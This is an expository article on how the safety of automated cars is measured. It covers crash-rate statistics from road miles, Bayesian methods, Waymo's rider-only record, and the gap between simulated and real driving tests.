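More miles would not have fixed the comparison between Autopilot and the national average either. The national average covers every kind of road, while Tesla intended Autosteer for highways and limited-access roads. The average also includes old cars with fewer safety features, and motorcycles, which have about 20 times the overall death rate per mile. And any safety record on Autopilot reflects the supervising driver as well as the system.

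### When the software or the road changes

The 3/n rule assumes that each mile is a trial of the same car in the same conditions. But developers keep changing the software, often to fix faults found during testing.

A repair should make the car safer, but miles driven before the repair cannot prove that it did. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discussed this problem in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, for systems such as aircraft controls, which were commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They pointed out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the system. The only way they saw to gain high confidence in a repair was to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure caused by the repair.

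They also explained why testing and repair bring diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so engineers remove them early, and the remaining faults cause failures less often and take longer to find. In data from one command-and-control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Self-driving cars face a similar problem with rare road situations, each of which may appear only once in many millions of miles.

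Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, and points out that dividing them into smaller groups would reduce the statistical power. If a developer restarted the count with every release, few releases would stay in service long enough to accumulate useful mileage. Waymo's fleet has grown quickly, so recent versions account for most of the miles. The pooled rate is a fair measure of what the service has done so far, but it is weaker evidence about a new release, because a new fault would barely change an average built up over years.

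Changes of place and season have a similar effect, because miles in dry weather provide very little evidence about icy roads. A large total can also hide how small a share of the miles came from situations where the system is weakest.

The assumption that crashes are independent can also fail. Cars in a fleet often run the same software, so a single fault may cause several crashes under the right conditions. The Poisson interval then understates the uncertainty.

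### Using less severe crashes as a proxy

Because deaths are rare, researchers can count more frequent events, such as injuries, as a proxy. According to the RAND table, it takes 275 million miles without a death to show that a car matches the human death rate, but only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it matches the human injury rate.

The weakness is in inferring deaths from injuries, which assumes that the automated car's injury crashes are no deadlier than those of human drivers. A fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes would still match the human death rate if each remaining crash were 5.6 times as likely to kill. That could happen if a system avoided most low-speed collisions but failed to brake at 74 mph for a trailer, as Autopilot did at Williston.

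Waymo's data give some evidence that its remaining crashes are milder than those of human drivers. Its published crash reductions imply that about 3 of its 183 injury crashes, or 1.6%, involved a serious injury or death. For human drivers over the same distance, the share is 5.7%. This makes injuries a more credible proxy for deaths in this fleet, though three crashes are few and serious injuries may not track deaths closely.

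Another possible proxy is the disengagement, when a test car hands control to its safety driver or the safety driver takes over. Disengagements are far more frequent than crashes, and California makes companies report them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) argued against using them as a measure of safety. A nervous driver may take over when the car was about to behave correctly, while a dangerous moment that neither the driver nor the car notices leaves no record. As the software improves, drivers may also trust it more and intervene less, which can lower the rate without making the car safer. If regulators judged companies by this number, the companies would have an incentive to discourage takeovers.

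### Adding earlier evidence to the miles

The 3/n rule leaves out what engineers learned before the car went on the road. Bayesian methods include it in a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible crash rates, which an assessor updates as the miles accumulate. Unlike the 3/n rule, this gives the probability that the car's crash rate is below a given bound.

Choosing the prior is difficult. When a fleet has had few deaths or none, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and nobody has the evidence to assign a probability to every possible death rate of a new car. Zhao and colleagues reduce this problem with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor makes only a limited statement, such as being 90% confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, and the method finds the most pessimistic prior that fits that statement.

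In this example, the most pessimistic prior assigns the remaining 10% probability to the car being only about as safe as a human driver. The odds that the car is very safe therefore start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. A car as safe as a human driver has a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, while a car 100 times safer has a 99% chance. Driving that far without a death therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.1, which is just enough to reach 19 to 1. The assessor needs 69 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million.

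With a prior confidence of 10% instead of 90%, the same method requires 476 million miles, so the reduction in required miles depends entirely on what the assessor believed beforehand. No road test could have established that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver, because that means one death in about 9 billion miles.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of this confidence could come from a separate safety system that uses no learned components and has a simple job, such as stopping the car safely. Engineers could verify this system by conventional methods. But it would help only with dangers it could recognise, and at Williston nothing in the car's data indicated that the car had detected the truck. Littlewood and Strigini had already concluded that combining different kinds of evidence lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not enough to meet the most extreme requirements.

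The method requires a very large number of miles once people have died. After 43 deaths, it takes 79 billion miles to support a death rate 20% below that of human drivers, even with the 90% prior. The standard calculation requires about 5 billion.

### Carrying old miles over to a new version

Bayesian methods also let an assessor give partial weight to the miles driven before a change, instead of counting them fully or discarding them. Zhao and colleagues considered a car that has completed the 69 million death-free miles and then receives a new software version or moves to a new city. The number of additional miles it needs depends on how confident the assessor is that the change has not made the car less safe.

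| Confidence that the car is no less safe after the change | Further death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

One percentage point of doubt that the new version is at least as safe as the old one adds 19 million miles to the driving required. At 80% confidence, the new version needs more driving than the old one did, because the assessor started with a strong belief in the old version's safety but knows only that the new version is probably no worse.

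In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) imagined a car with unchanged software moving from winter to summer driving in the same city. They assumed that 14% of situations were difficult in winter and 9% in summer, and used this to justify 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous. Under these assumptions, 1,000 winter situations without a failure could replace only about 120 summer ones. Beyond a certain point, more winter driving added almost nothing, because it could not remove the doubt about whether the two seasons were comparable. Evidence may therefore lose value quickly even when conditions get easier, although these numbers are illustrative and not from a real fleet.

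These calculations also need detailed records. A safety monitor can brake for no reason or fail to brake for a real hazard, and a log that records only "failure" does not show which happened. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even if the assessor tries to be cautious.

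### What Waymo's 271.3 million miles can settle

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation for deaths. The first three rows of the table below follow from the reductions Waymo publishes, and the last applies the 2025 national death rate to the same distance.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's count | 95% interval for Waymo |
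|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 157 to 212 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 63 to 100 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| Death | About 3 | Not published separately | None |

For injuries and airbag deployments, chance cannot explain the difference, because even the top of each interval is less than a quarter of the human figure. The reduction in serious injuries is also clear, but its size is less certain, with an interval from about 85% to 99%. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time, so the count of three could rise. The intervals account only for chance, so they would not reveal an error in the human benchmark.

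The gap between 271.3 million miles and the trillions that Americans drive each year matters little, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller fleet. Waymo tested this with an earlier total of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, and found that the uncertainty interval barely changed once the human benchmark included more than 100 million miles.

The miles driven in a single city can still be too few to show an improvement over human drivers. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over that distance. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.35 crashes per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22, so the Atlanta record alone does not show that Waymo's cars have fewer of these crashes. The Los Angeles record does, because 67.1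 million miles without such a crash give an upper bound of 0.045, below the human rate of 0.15.

Deaths are the hardest outcome to judge. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo car, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the national rate. With a single death, it would take about 430 million miles to reach the same bound. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis because it covers all American roads. Waymo has published local benchmarks for fatal crashes, but says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison.

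A large improvement would be much easier to demonstrate than a small one. If the death rate for Waymo's cars were 80% below the national rate, there would be an 87% chance of showing that they were safer than the average driver after about 570 million miles. Waymo says it drives millions of miles a week, so it could reach that distance within a few years. But the result would describe all the software versions that had driven those miles, including many no longer in use.

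## Why can a simulator not settle how a car will do on the road?

A simulated crash rate depends on assumptions about how often each traffic situation occurs and how the car and the people around it would respond. Engineers take these assumptions from models of the real world, and running more simulated miles does not correct errors in the models. Simulation is still one of the best ways to find faults before they hurt anyone.

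### What simulation does well

In a simulator, engineers can create dangerous situations cheaply and on demand without anyone getting hurt, run many tests at once, and repeat them all for every new software version.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware, an open-source automated driving system, in a virtual copy of the University of Michigan's test track. Autoware attempted about 3,500 laps in traffic, which took around 936 hours on cloud servers. In one small roundabout, Autoware changed its path when another car edged in, then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in certain relative positions, so a fixed list of tests could easily have missed it. The researchers reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it.

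The team also saw Autoware stop in the middle of an intersection on a green light. It was yielding to a car on the crossing road, because its software did not account for traffic lights and predicted that the car would run a red one.

Neither discovery depended on an accurate crash rate, and both faults were worth knowing about even if the simulated traffic was somewhat unrealistic. Estimating how many crashes a car will have per million miles is much harder.

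### The crash rate as a sum

A car's crash rate on the road is a sum over all the situations it meets:

crash rate = sum of (how often a situation occurs per mile) × (chance of a crash when it occurs)

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write this as P(A) = E[P(A|x)], where A is a crash and x is a driving situation sampled as often as it occurs in natural traffic. The table below uses invented numbers to show how the sum works.

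| Situation | Times per million miles | Chance of a serious crash | Serious crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes hard | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |
| Another car cuts in closely | 200 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 |
| A crossing driver runs a red light | 5 | 1 in 250 | 0.02 |
| Total | | | 0.05 |

A simulator can be wrong about how often a situation occurs, how likely the car is to crash in it, or both. When both are wrong, the errors multiply. Suppose that, compared with the simulator, drivers on the road run red lights twice as often and the car is three times as likely to crash when they do. That row then contributes 0.12 instead of 0.02, and the total triples to 0.15. Errors in different rows can also cancel out, so a correct total does not prove that each row is correct.

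A simulator must be very accurate in common situations because each one is so unlikely to end in a crash. Suppose real cameras have a brief fault that the simulator leaves out, and that it causes a crash in 1 of every 50,000 cases where the car ahead brakes hard. The simulator would still give the right outcome in 99,998 of every 100,000 cases, but if it predicted one crash in those 100,000 cases, there would really be three.

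### Sensors, brakes and other drivers

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, divides a test into six parts, each of which can be real or simulated: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensors, the car's estimate of its own position, the steering and braking, and the computer that runs the driving software. An error in any of them can change the simulated chance of a crash.

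Simulated camera images can differ from real ones in their lighting, road markings and vehicle shapes. Even when two images look alike to a person, a neural network may respond to them differently. Simulated rain might also look convincing but weaken the lidar signal too little, so that the car detects a pedestrian earlier than it would in a real storm. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), on simulated rain for sensor tests, argues that engineers need to know how large such a difference is and whether it changes the conclusion of the test.

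Some tests skip the sensors and give the planning software a perfect list of the objects around the car. Liu and colleagues did this with Autoware and acknowledge that it is a simplification. This is reasonable for testing planning, but it excludes every crash that begins with a failure to detect something. In a simulation of the Williston crash, such a list would have included the trailer's position, which the real car lacked.

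The physical car also behaves differently from its model. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) lists actuator delays, such as the time brakes take to respond to a command, among the things that simulators cannot fully reproduce. A car at 30 mph travels 44 feet per second, so if its brakes respond 0.2 seconds later than in the simulator, it starts to slow down about 9 feet further on. If both cars brake at 0.7 g and the simulated one stops just short of a pedestrian, the real one hits the pedestrian at about 14 mph.

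Researchers have paid less attention to this part of the gap. Of the 235 studies in the review, 99 did not model steering and braking at all and 92 left out the control computer, while only 11 left out the road and weather.

Other road users are harder to model than brakes because they make decisions. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, note that popular simulators usually move other vehicles by simple rules or along recorded paths. A rule for how closely to follow the car ahead can reproduce the general flow of traffic, but not the full variety of individual driving. If every simulated driver keeps a safe distance, a test car that brakes hard for no reason will never be hit from behind. On a real road, the driver behind might hit it because they are following too closely or looking at a phone.

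Unrealistic drivers can also make a test too hard. Liu and colleagues tested how Autoware handled a vehicle that cut in at a constant speed and did not respond to the test car. A human driver might have noticed the danger and moved back.

### Replay and closed-loop simulation

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by using recordings of real drives. In a replay test, also called an open-loop test, they feed recorded sensor data to new software and look at what it detects and what commands it gives. The commands have no effect on the recording, so if the software brakes half a second later than the recorded car did, the next image still shows the view from the recorded car's position.

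In a closed-loop simulation, the software's commands move the virtual car, which changes what its sensors detect next. Testers can therefore see how small errors develop. If the car drifts slightly within its lane, its view of the road changes, and the software may then correct the drift or make it worse. A replay of recorded driving cannot show which would happen, because the recorded car never drifted.

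Closed-loop tests still need the other road users to respond. Some simulators let the test car move freely but keep everyone else on their recorded paths. Suppose a van driver in the recording slowed down to let the car merge, but the new software hesitates and merges a second later. The simulated van slows down exactly as before, and the merge succeeds, although a real driver might have given up waiting and closed the gap.

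A simulator can also produce a crash that probably wouldn't happen on the road. Suppose the car waited for a van to pass in the recorded drive, but the new software merges well ahead of it. The simulated van keeps to its recorded speed and hits the back of the car, whereas almost any real driver would have slowed down.

According to Rahmani and colleagues, one requirement that earlier surveys neglected is that a simulation should remain valid after the car does something different from what it did in the recording. Traffic models that learn from many drives can make other vehicles respond more realistically. But each recording contains only one outcome, so it cannot show what another driver would have done if the car had hesitated.

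*The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a simulation that follows a real event and then switches to camera and lidar images generated by a neural network, so the simulated car is no longer limited to the recorded viewpoint. However, a learned simulator that matches a recording may still be wrong once the car leaves the recorded path, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out in their review.

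### False confidence and false alarms

A simulator creates false confidence when the car passes a test that it would fail in reality, and a false alarm when the car fails only in the simulator. False alarms waste engineers' time on faults that do not exist and may lead them to make the car needlessly cautious. False confidence is more dangerous because it leaves real faults in cars that carry passengers.

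An overall agreement rate can hide both. Suppose engineers could run 1,000 dangerous situations in a simulator and also on the road, with these results:

| | Crash on the road | No crash on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Crash in the simulator | 10 | 10 |
| No crash in the simulator | 10 | 970 |

The simulator misses 10 of the 20 real crashes and predicts 10 others that don't happen, even though it gives the right result in 98% of the situations and the right total number of crashes.

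Engineers can reduce false confidence with a stricter standard, such as requiring the simulated car to stop at least six feet from a pedestrian instead of just avoiding contact. This leaves a margin for late braking or slippery roads, but also produces more false alarms. It does little to protect a pedestrian whom the real sensors would miss completely.

### Wrong frequencies and missing situations

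A simulator that gave the correct chance of a crash in every situation would still produce the wrong crash rate if it made those situations occur too often or too rarely. Their frequency depends on the data used to build the simulator. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes a method that generates virtual crashes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. Those drives contained many interactions between vehicles in neighbouring lanes, so lane-change conflicts were also more frequent among the generated crashes. The overall mix of crash types was still fairly close to that in real crash records.

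Recordings of ordinary driving contain very few crashes, so Liu and colleagues had to add human errors to their simulated traffic. At any moment, a simulated driver had a small probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers adjusted the error probabilities to bring the simulated mix of crashes closer to official statistics. The simulated human drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021.

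This is a close match, but the method adjusts the errors to fit crash statistics, so the match is weaker evidence than an independent prediction would be. It is also limited to traffic among human drivers, who may behave differently around a car with nobody at the wheel.

A situation that nobody thought to model never occurs in a simulator, no matter how many miles are simulated. Suppose a car on the road meets such a situation once per 10 million miles, or 0.1 times per million, and has a 50% chance of a serious crash each time. That adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 serious crashes per million miles, almost a quarter of the human benchmark of 0.21 on Waymo's routes. A car with a simulated rate of 0.17 would appear 19% safer than human drivers, but its true rate would be 0.22, slightly worse than theirs.

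Road driving would reveal such a weakness. Over Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles, a fleet with this weakness would encounter the situation about 27 times and have about 14 serious crashes as a result. Waymo's data imply only three crashes with a serious injury or death from all causes, so its cars almost certainly had no weakness this serious on those streets. A company without a comparable record can't rule out such a weakness.

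The same risk could come from 100 different situations that each occur once per billion miles. After 271.3 million miles, a fleet would probably have met only about 24 of them. Its crash record would reflect the combined risk of all 100, but its engineers would not know about the 76 or so it had not met and could not add them to the simulator.

Generated worlds help with events that engineers can imagine but have rarely recorded. Waymo says its World Model can simulate a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. Engineers can then see how the software might respond to such events, but not how often they occur. Because hardly any recordings of them exist, it is also difficult to check whether the simulated sensor signals are realistic.

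The situations missing from a simulator are sometimes ordinary. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. The roundabout fault in Autoware arose in normal traffic and took only an unlucky arrangement of two cars.

### Testing dangerous situations more often

Some tests deliberately concentrate on difficult cases. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware on 14 driving skills this way, and it passed six. It hit the pedestrian in 79% of the tests in which someone crossed the road away from a crosswalk. Because the researchers left out the easy cases and included more of the risky ones, this does not mean that Autoware would hit 79% of such pedestrians on the road.

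Importance sampling is a way to concentrate on dangerous cases and still estimate a crash rate. Let p(x) be the frequency of situation x in the traffic model, c(x) the chance of a crash in it, and q(x) the frequency with which the engineers choose to test it. The crash rate does not change if every term is multiplied and divided by q(x):

sum of p(x) × c(x) = sum of q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × c(x)

The engineers therefore sample test situations from q(x) and weight each crash by p(x)/q(x). If they test a situation 5,000 times as often as it occurs on the road, each crash in it gets a weight of 1/5,000.

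Suppose that in the traffic model, a driver runs a red light in front of the test car on 1 trip in 10,000, and that the car crashes in 1 of 50 such encounters and never otherwise. A million ordinary simulated trips would then produce about two crashes, far too few for a reliable estimate of the crash rate.

Now suppose a driver runs a red light on half of the simulated trips. A million trips produce 500,000 encounters and about 10,000 crashes. Each crash is weighted by the real frequency of these encounters divided by the simulated frequency, (1/10,000) ÷ (1/2) = 1/5,000, and 10,000 ÷ 5,000 gives the same rate of 2 per million. With 10,000 crashes, the typical random error is about 1%, a precision that ordinary simulation would need 5 billion trips to reach.

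Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) estimated in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* that 1,000 simulated miles could expose a car to as many dangerous lane changes as 2 million to 20 million miles on the road. They based the simulated lane changes on driving data from Michigan.

But the weights contain p(x), how often situation x occurs in the traffic model. If real drivers run red lights on 1 trip in 2,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the true crash rate is 10 per million trips. The calculation will still give 2, and simulating more trips will only shrink the random error. Researchers call importance sampling "unbiased" because its average answer matches that of ordinary simulation with the same traffic model, but Liu and colleagues stress that the model itself must match real traffic. A situation missing from the model has a p(x) of zero, so its weight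 is also zero.

The choice of tests also affects the estimate. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) states that the method gives the right average only if q(x) is above zero for every situation in the model that could lead to a crash. If the tests include a dangerous situation only very rarely, the estimate can be far off until that situation comes up. With a strictly limited number of tests, the estimate may not reach an accurate value at all, according to *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024).

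To decide which manoeuvres to test more often, Liu and colleagues multiply how common each one is by the chance that it leads to a crash. They estimate this chance from a model of human driving because they treat the car's software as unknown. The method works well where people and software have trouble with the same things, but it is less efficient at finding failures that a human would rarely have, such as not detecting a trailer in clear weather.

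With this method, the researchers estimated that Autoware would crash about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Even if that rate were ten times too high, Autoware would still crash about 100 times as often as a person. But when a car's crash rate is close to the human rate, a twofold error could make a safer car look more dangerous than a human driver, or a more dangerous one look safer.

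### Checking the simulator against the road

Measuring and correcting a simulator's error requires comparing its results with real driving. Repeating a simulation reduces random variation but does not correct any error in the model. Using several simulators does not solve the problem either, because they may share mistaken assumptions.

Engineers can use real data to correct simulated results. Suppose a car passes other vehicles at an average distance of 2.0 metres in simulation. In a smaller set of events that engineers have both simulated and recorded on the road, the simulated distance is on average 0.3 metres too large. The corrected estimate is then 1.7 metres.

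*Sim2Val* (2025) used a more refined version of this correction to estimate how close a car came to other objects at intersections. With 138 real events and 781 simulated ones, the estimate was as precise as one from 807 real events alone. Simulation reduced the road data needed by a factor of almost six because the simulated and real distances were almost perfectly correlated, and because every event has a closest distance. But serious crashes are so rare that in nearly all pairs of real and simulated events neither car would crash, so the pairs would show almost nothing about errors in the simulated crash rate.

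The more severe the crash, the less evidence there is to check a simulator against. Waymo's record includes 183 injury crashes, enough to detect a simulator that is wrong by a third, but only three of them involved a serious injury or death. Three is too few to rule out either a simulator that predicted one such crash over the same distance or one that predicted eight. To validate a simulator for fatal crashes, engineers would need many more miles on the road, which they hoped to avoid by using the simulator.

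Track tests can provide some of the missing comparisons without endangering anyone. At the Michigan track, Liu and colleagues put a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms and moved them into the path of a Tesla Model 3 using Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system. The Tesla drove at about 20 mph and avoided a collision in all ten tests. But even if those ten had been a random sample of such situations, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The dummies followed programmed paths, so the tests could not show how a real driver or child would react to the car.

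Many studies of the reality gap do not measure safety outcomes. In the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 107 of the 235 studies compared sensor signals or perception results, but only 34 measured outcomes such as collisions or near misses. A more realistic simulated image helps predict crashes only if it changes what the car does.

A successful comparison also applies only to the conditions in which engineers made it. United Nations guidelines discussed in the review recommend that developers justify any conclusions beyond those conditions. If the developer retrains the driving software or replaces a sensor, some earlier comparisons may no longer hold, and engineers have to work out which to repeat.

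## How closely have simulated tests matched real ones?

Simulated tests have closely matched real ones on some average measures, such as how near a car comes to other vehicles. They have predicted much less reliably whether a particular test ends in a crash. In some experiments the simulated car failed tests that the real car passed, and in others the reverse happened.

### One small car in four test modes

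In 2025, Lambertenghi and colleagues drove a small-scale car around indoor tracks and repeated the drives with a digital twin, a virtual copy of the car and its surroundings. The main track fitted into a 4-by-4-metre square. The car had a camera and a depth sensor that served as its lidar. All the obstacles were stationary.

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) had already compared virtual and physical driving, when it was still unclear whether simulated results would carry over to the real world. The 2025 experiment added two intermediate modes, which helped the researchers find out where the differences came from.

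| Test mode | Car | Sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Simulated |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with simulated objects added |
| Real driving | Real | Real |

In the two intermediate modes, cameras around the room tracked the real car 100 times a second, and the simulator generated its data from the matching position on the virtual track.

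The researchers tested two kinds of driving software. One was a single neural network that converted camera images directly into driving commands, which they had trained on 50 laps of real driving in the main room. The other used separate modules to find obstacles in the depth data, plan a path around them, and control the steering and speed.

### Failures that did not transfer

On an easy course with obstacles on the straights, both systems completed every run in every mode. A harder course had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. The team also ran tests in a second room with a different floor, background and lane markings. The table shows how many runs ended with the car hitting an obstacle or leaving its lane.

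| Course and software | Real driving | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard course, single network | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard course, modular | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Second room, single network | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Second room, modular | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

On the hard course, pure simulation predicted problems for the single network that did not occur in the real test, and it missed problems that the modular system did have. In the second room, it missed problems with the single network too. Making the simulated test stricter or more lenient could not have corrected both kinds of error.

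Pure simulation also ranked the two systems wrongly. The modular system did better on the simulated hard course, but it failed half of its real runs, while the network completed all of its runs.

Mixed-reality tests produced the same number of failures as real driving in every row, and the modular system hit an obstacle at the same place in both. The exact match of four failures in eight runs is partly luck. If the true failure rate were one half in both modes, two sets of eight runs would give equal counts only about 20% of the time. Chance is much less likely to explain the network's result on the hard course. If its failure rate were the same in simulation and in reality, a split as extreme as five failures to none would occur less than 1% of the time.

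### Movement errors and image errors

To measure errors in the simulated car's movement, the researchers sent identical commands to it and the real car. On a straight where the real car travelled 2.87 metres on average, the simulated one went 0.87 metres too far. Its turning radius was 45% too small on left turns but off by only 14% on right turns. The researchers suspect that the digital twin's developers calibrated it on right turns.

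Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removed nearly all of the error in distance and turning, as expected when a real car does the moving. But the single network still left the track in all five runs on the hard course. Its path on that course differed from its real-world path by 3.25 metres in pure simulation, 3.55 metres in vehicle-in-the-loop testing, and only 0.30 metres in mixed reality.

This suggests that the simulated images were the cause. The simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 for structural similarity to the real ones, and the mixed-reality images scored 0.93, on a scale where identical images score 1. A high score was expected for the mixed-reality images because most of each one was real, so it does not show that the team could have generated the whole scene accurately.

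For the modular system, the researchers bypassed the obstacle detector and gave the planner the exact position of each obstacle. The real and simulated cars then each completed all eight runs on the hard course. The real car's earlier failures had therefore come from detection, and they had not appeared in simulation because the simulated depth data were too clean.

The results are hard to apply to full-size cars. In the straight-line tests, the car averaged about 0.6 metres per second, slower than walking pace. The researchers acknowledge that the simple tracks and the simulator's unrealistic images may have exaggerated the gap, but they expect full-scale vehicles and industrial simulators to have similar problems, though of a different size. The tests also had no moving traffic, so they did not measure errors in simulating how other people drive.

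### A hesitating pedestrian on a full-size track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, made a similar comparison with a full-size car. They used a Lincoln sedan running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, at the GoMentum Station test site in California. In a virtual copy of the site, the car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian stepped into the road, hesitated, then walked on.

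The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they hesitated. They simulated 1,294 versions and classed a version as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian, which happened in 2% of them. They then chose seven versions and ran them 23 times on the track, with a dummy as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Track runs | Runs with the same result |
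|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe | 15 | 14 (93.3%) |

In one run, the car braked, repeatedly inched forward while the dummy hesitated, and then hit it. Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In four of the other five unsafe runs, Apollo's planning software kept switching between yielding and going first. The simulator therefore led the researchers to real weaknesses and saved them a lot of work. They could not have tried 1,294 versions on the track, where preparation took eight people half a day and about 25 runs took another half day.

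Even with the 93.3% figure, the simulator could have missed far more dangerous cases than it identified. About 26 of the 1,294 versions were unsafe in simulation. If 62.5% of those were also unsafe in reality, the simulator correctly identified about 16. If one in 15 of the remaining 1,268 were unsafe in reality, it missed about 85.

That estimate is probably too high, because ten of the 15 "safe" runs used versions that the researchers had chosen because they were close to failure. In the five runs of clearly safe versions, the car always kept its distance. But five runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%.

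Track results also varied from run to run. In one version, the smallest distance between the car and the dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs, compared with 4.8 metres in simulation. Some of this variation may have come from the test equipment, since someone had to start the dummy by hand after a countdown.

To reduce the effect of such timing errors, Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs again using the timings they had measured. The simulated and real paths of the car still differed by 5 to 11 at their worst points, on a scale where a deviation of one metre or one second counts as 1. Repeated simulations of the same run differed from each other by only 1 to 4. The researchers concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough for its results alone to guarantee anything about the real car.

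They listed sensor data, vehicle movement, starting position and computer timing as possible causes, but did not measure how much each contributed. The four-mode experiment later separated the effects of sensor data and movement, though only for a small car.

### A real car in virtual traffic

*Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes tests in which a full-size automated car drove on highway and urban test tracks while a computer simulated other vehicles around it. The researchers had trained the simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, and reported that this made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

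This kind of test includes the real car's steering, brakes and tyres, and nobody gets hurt if it "hits" a virtual vehicle. But a virtual vehicle reflects no light or radar waves, so the test checks the car's ability to detect traffic only if engineers add the vehicle to the sensor data, as in mixed reality. As with other accelerated tests, the estimated crash rate depends on the traffic model. Liu and colleagues later used physical dummies in their track tests of a Tesla, so the car's own sensors had to detect them.

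### Reconstructed road drives

*Sim2Val*, by researchers at NVIDIA, Harvard and Stanford, compared real drives by full-size cars on ordinary roads with a neural network's reconstructions of the same drives, using the same driving software in both. Besides the 138 intersection events, it compared 75 events on curves. For both types of road, the correlation between simulated and real results was above 0.9, both for the closest distance to another vehicle and for how well the car kept to the centre of its lane.

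The correlation between simulated and real results, ρ, limits how much real testing a simulator can replace. A correlation of 1 means that the real result follows exactly from the simulated one, and 0 means that the simulated result does not help to predict it. Even with the best possible weighting and unlimited simulated events, engineers need 1 − ρ² times as many real tests as they would without the simulator to get an equally precise average. The table applies this formula to three correlations reported in *Sim2Val*.

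| Measure | Correlation | Share of tests still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, simulated and real | 0.995 | 1% |
| Less than one second from a collision at intersections, in two kinds of simulation | 0.43 | 82% |
| A four-legged robot's error in following speed commands, simulated and real | 0.07 | 99.5% |

The middle row compares a simulation in which other road users followed fixed paths with a more computationally demanding one in which they reacted. The fixed-path version predicted these near-collisions poorly, even though the comparison was with another simulation. For the robot, an additional model that also accounted for the commanded speed raised the correlation to 0.62, but about 62% of the real tests would still be needed.

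Crashes are harder to predict than average distances. A simulator could correctly predict whether a crash occurs in 98% of dangerous situations and still miss half of the real crashes, while predicting one false crash for each one it misses. Its predictions would then have a correlation of only 0.49 with real crashes, so it could replace at most about a quarter of the real tests.

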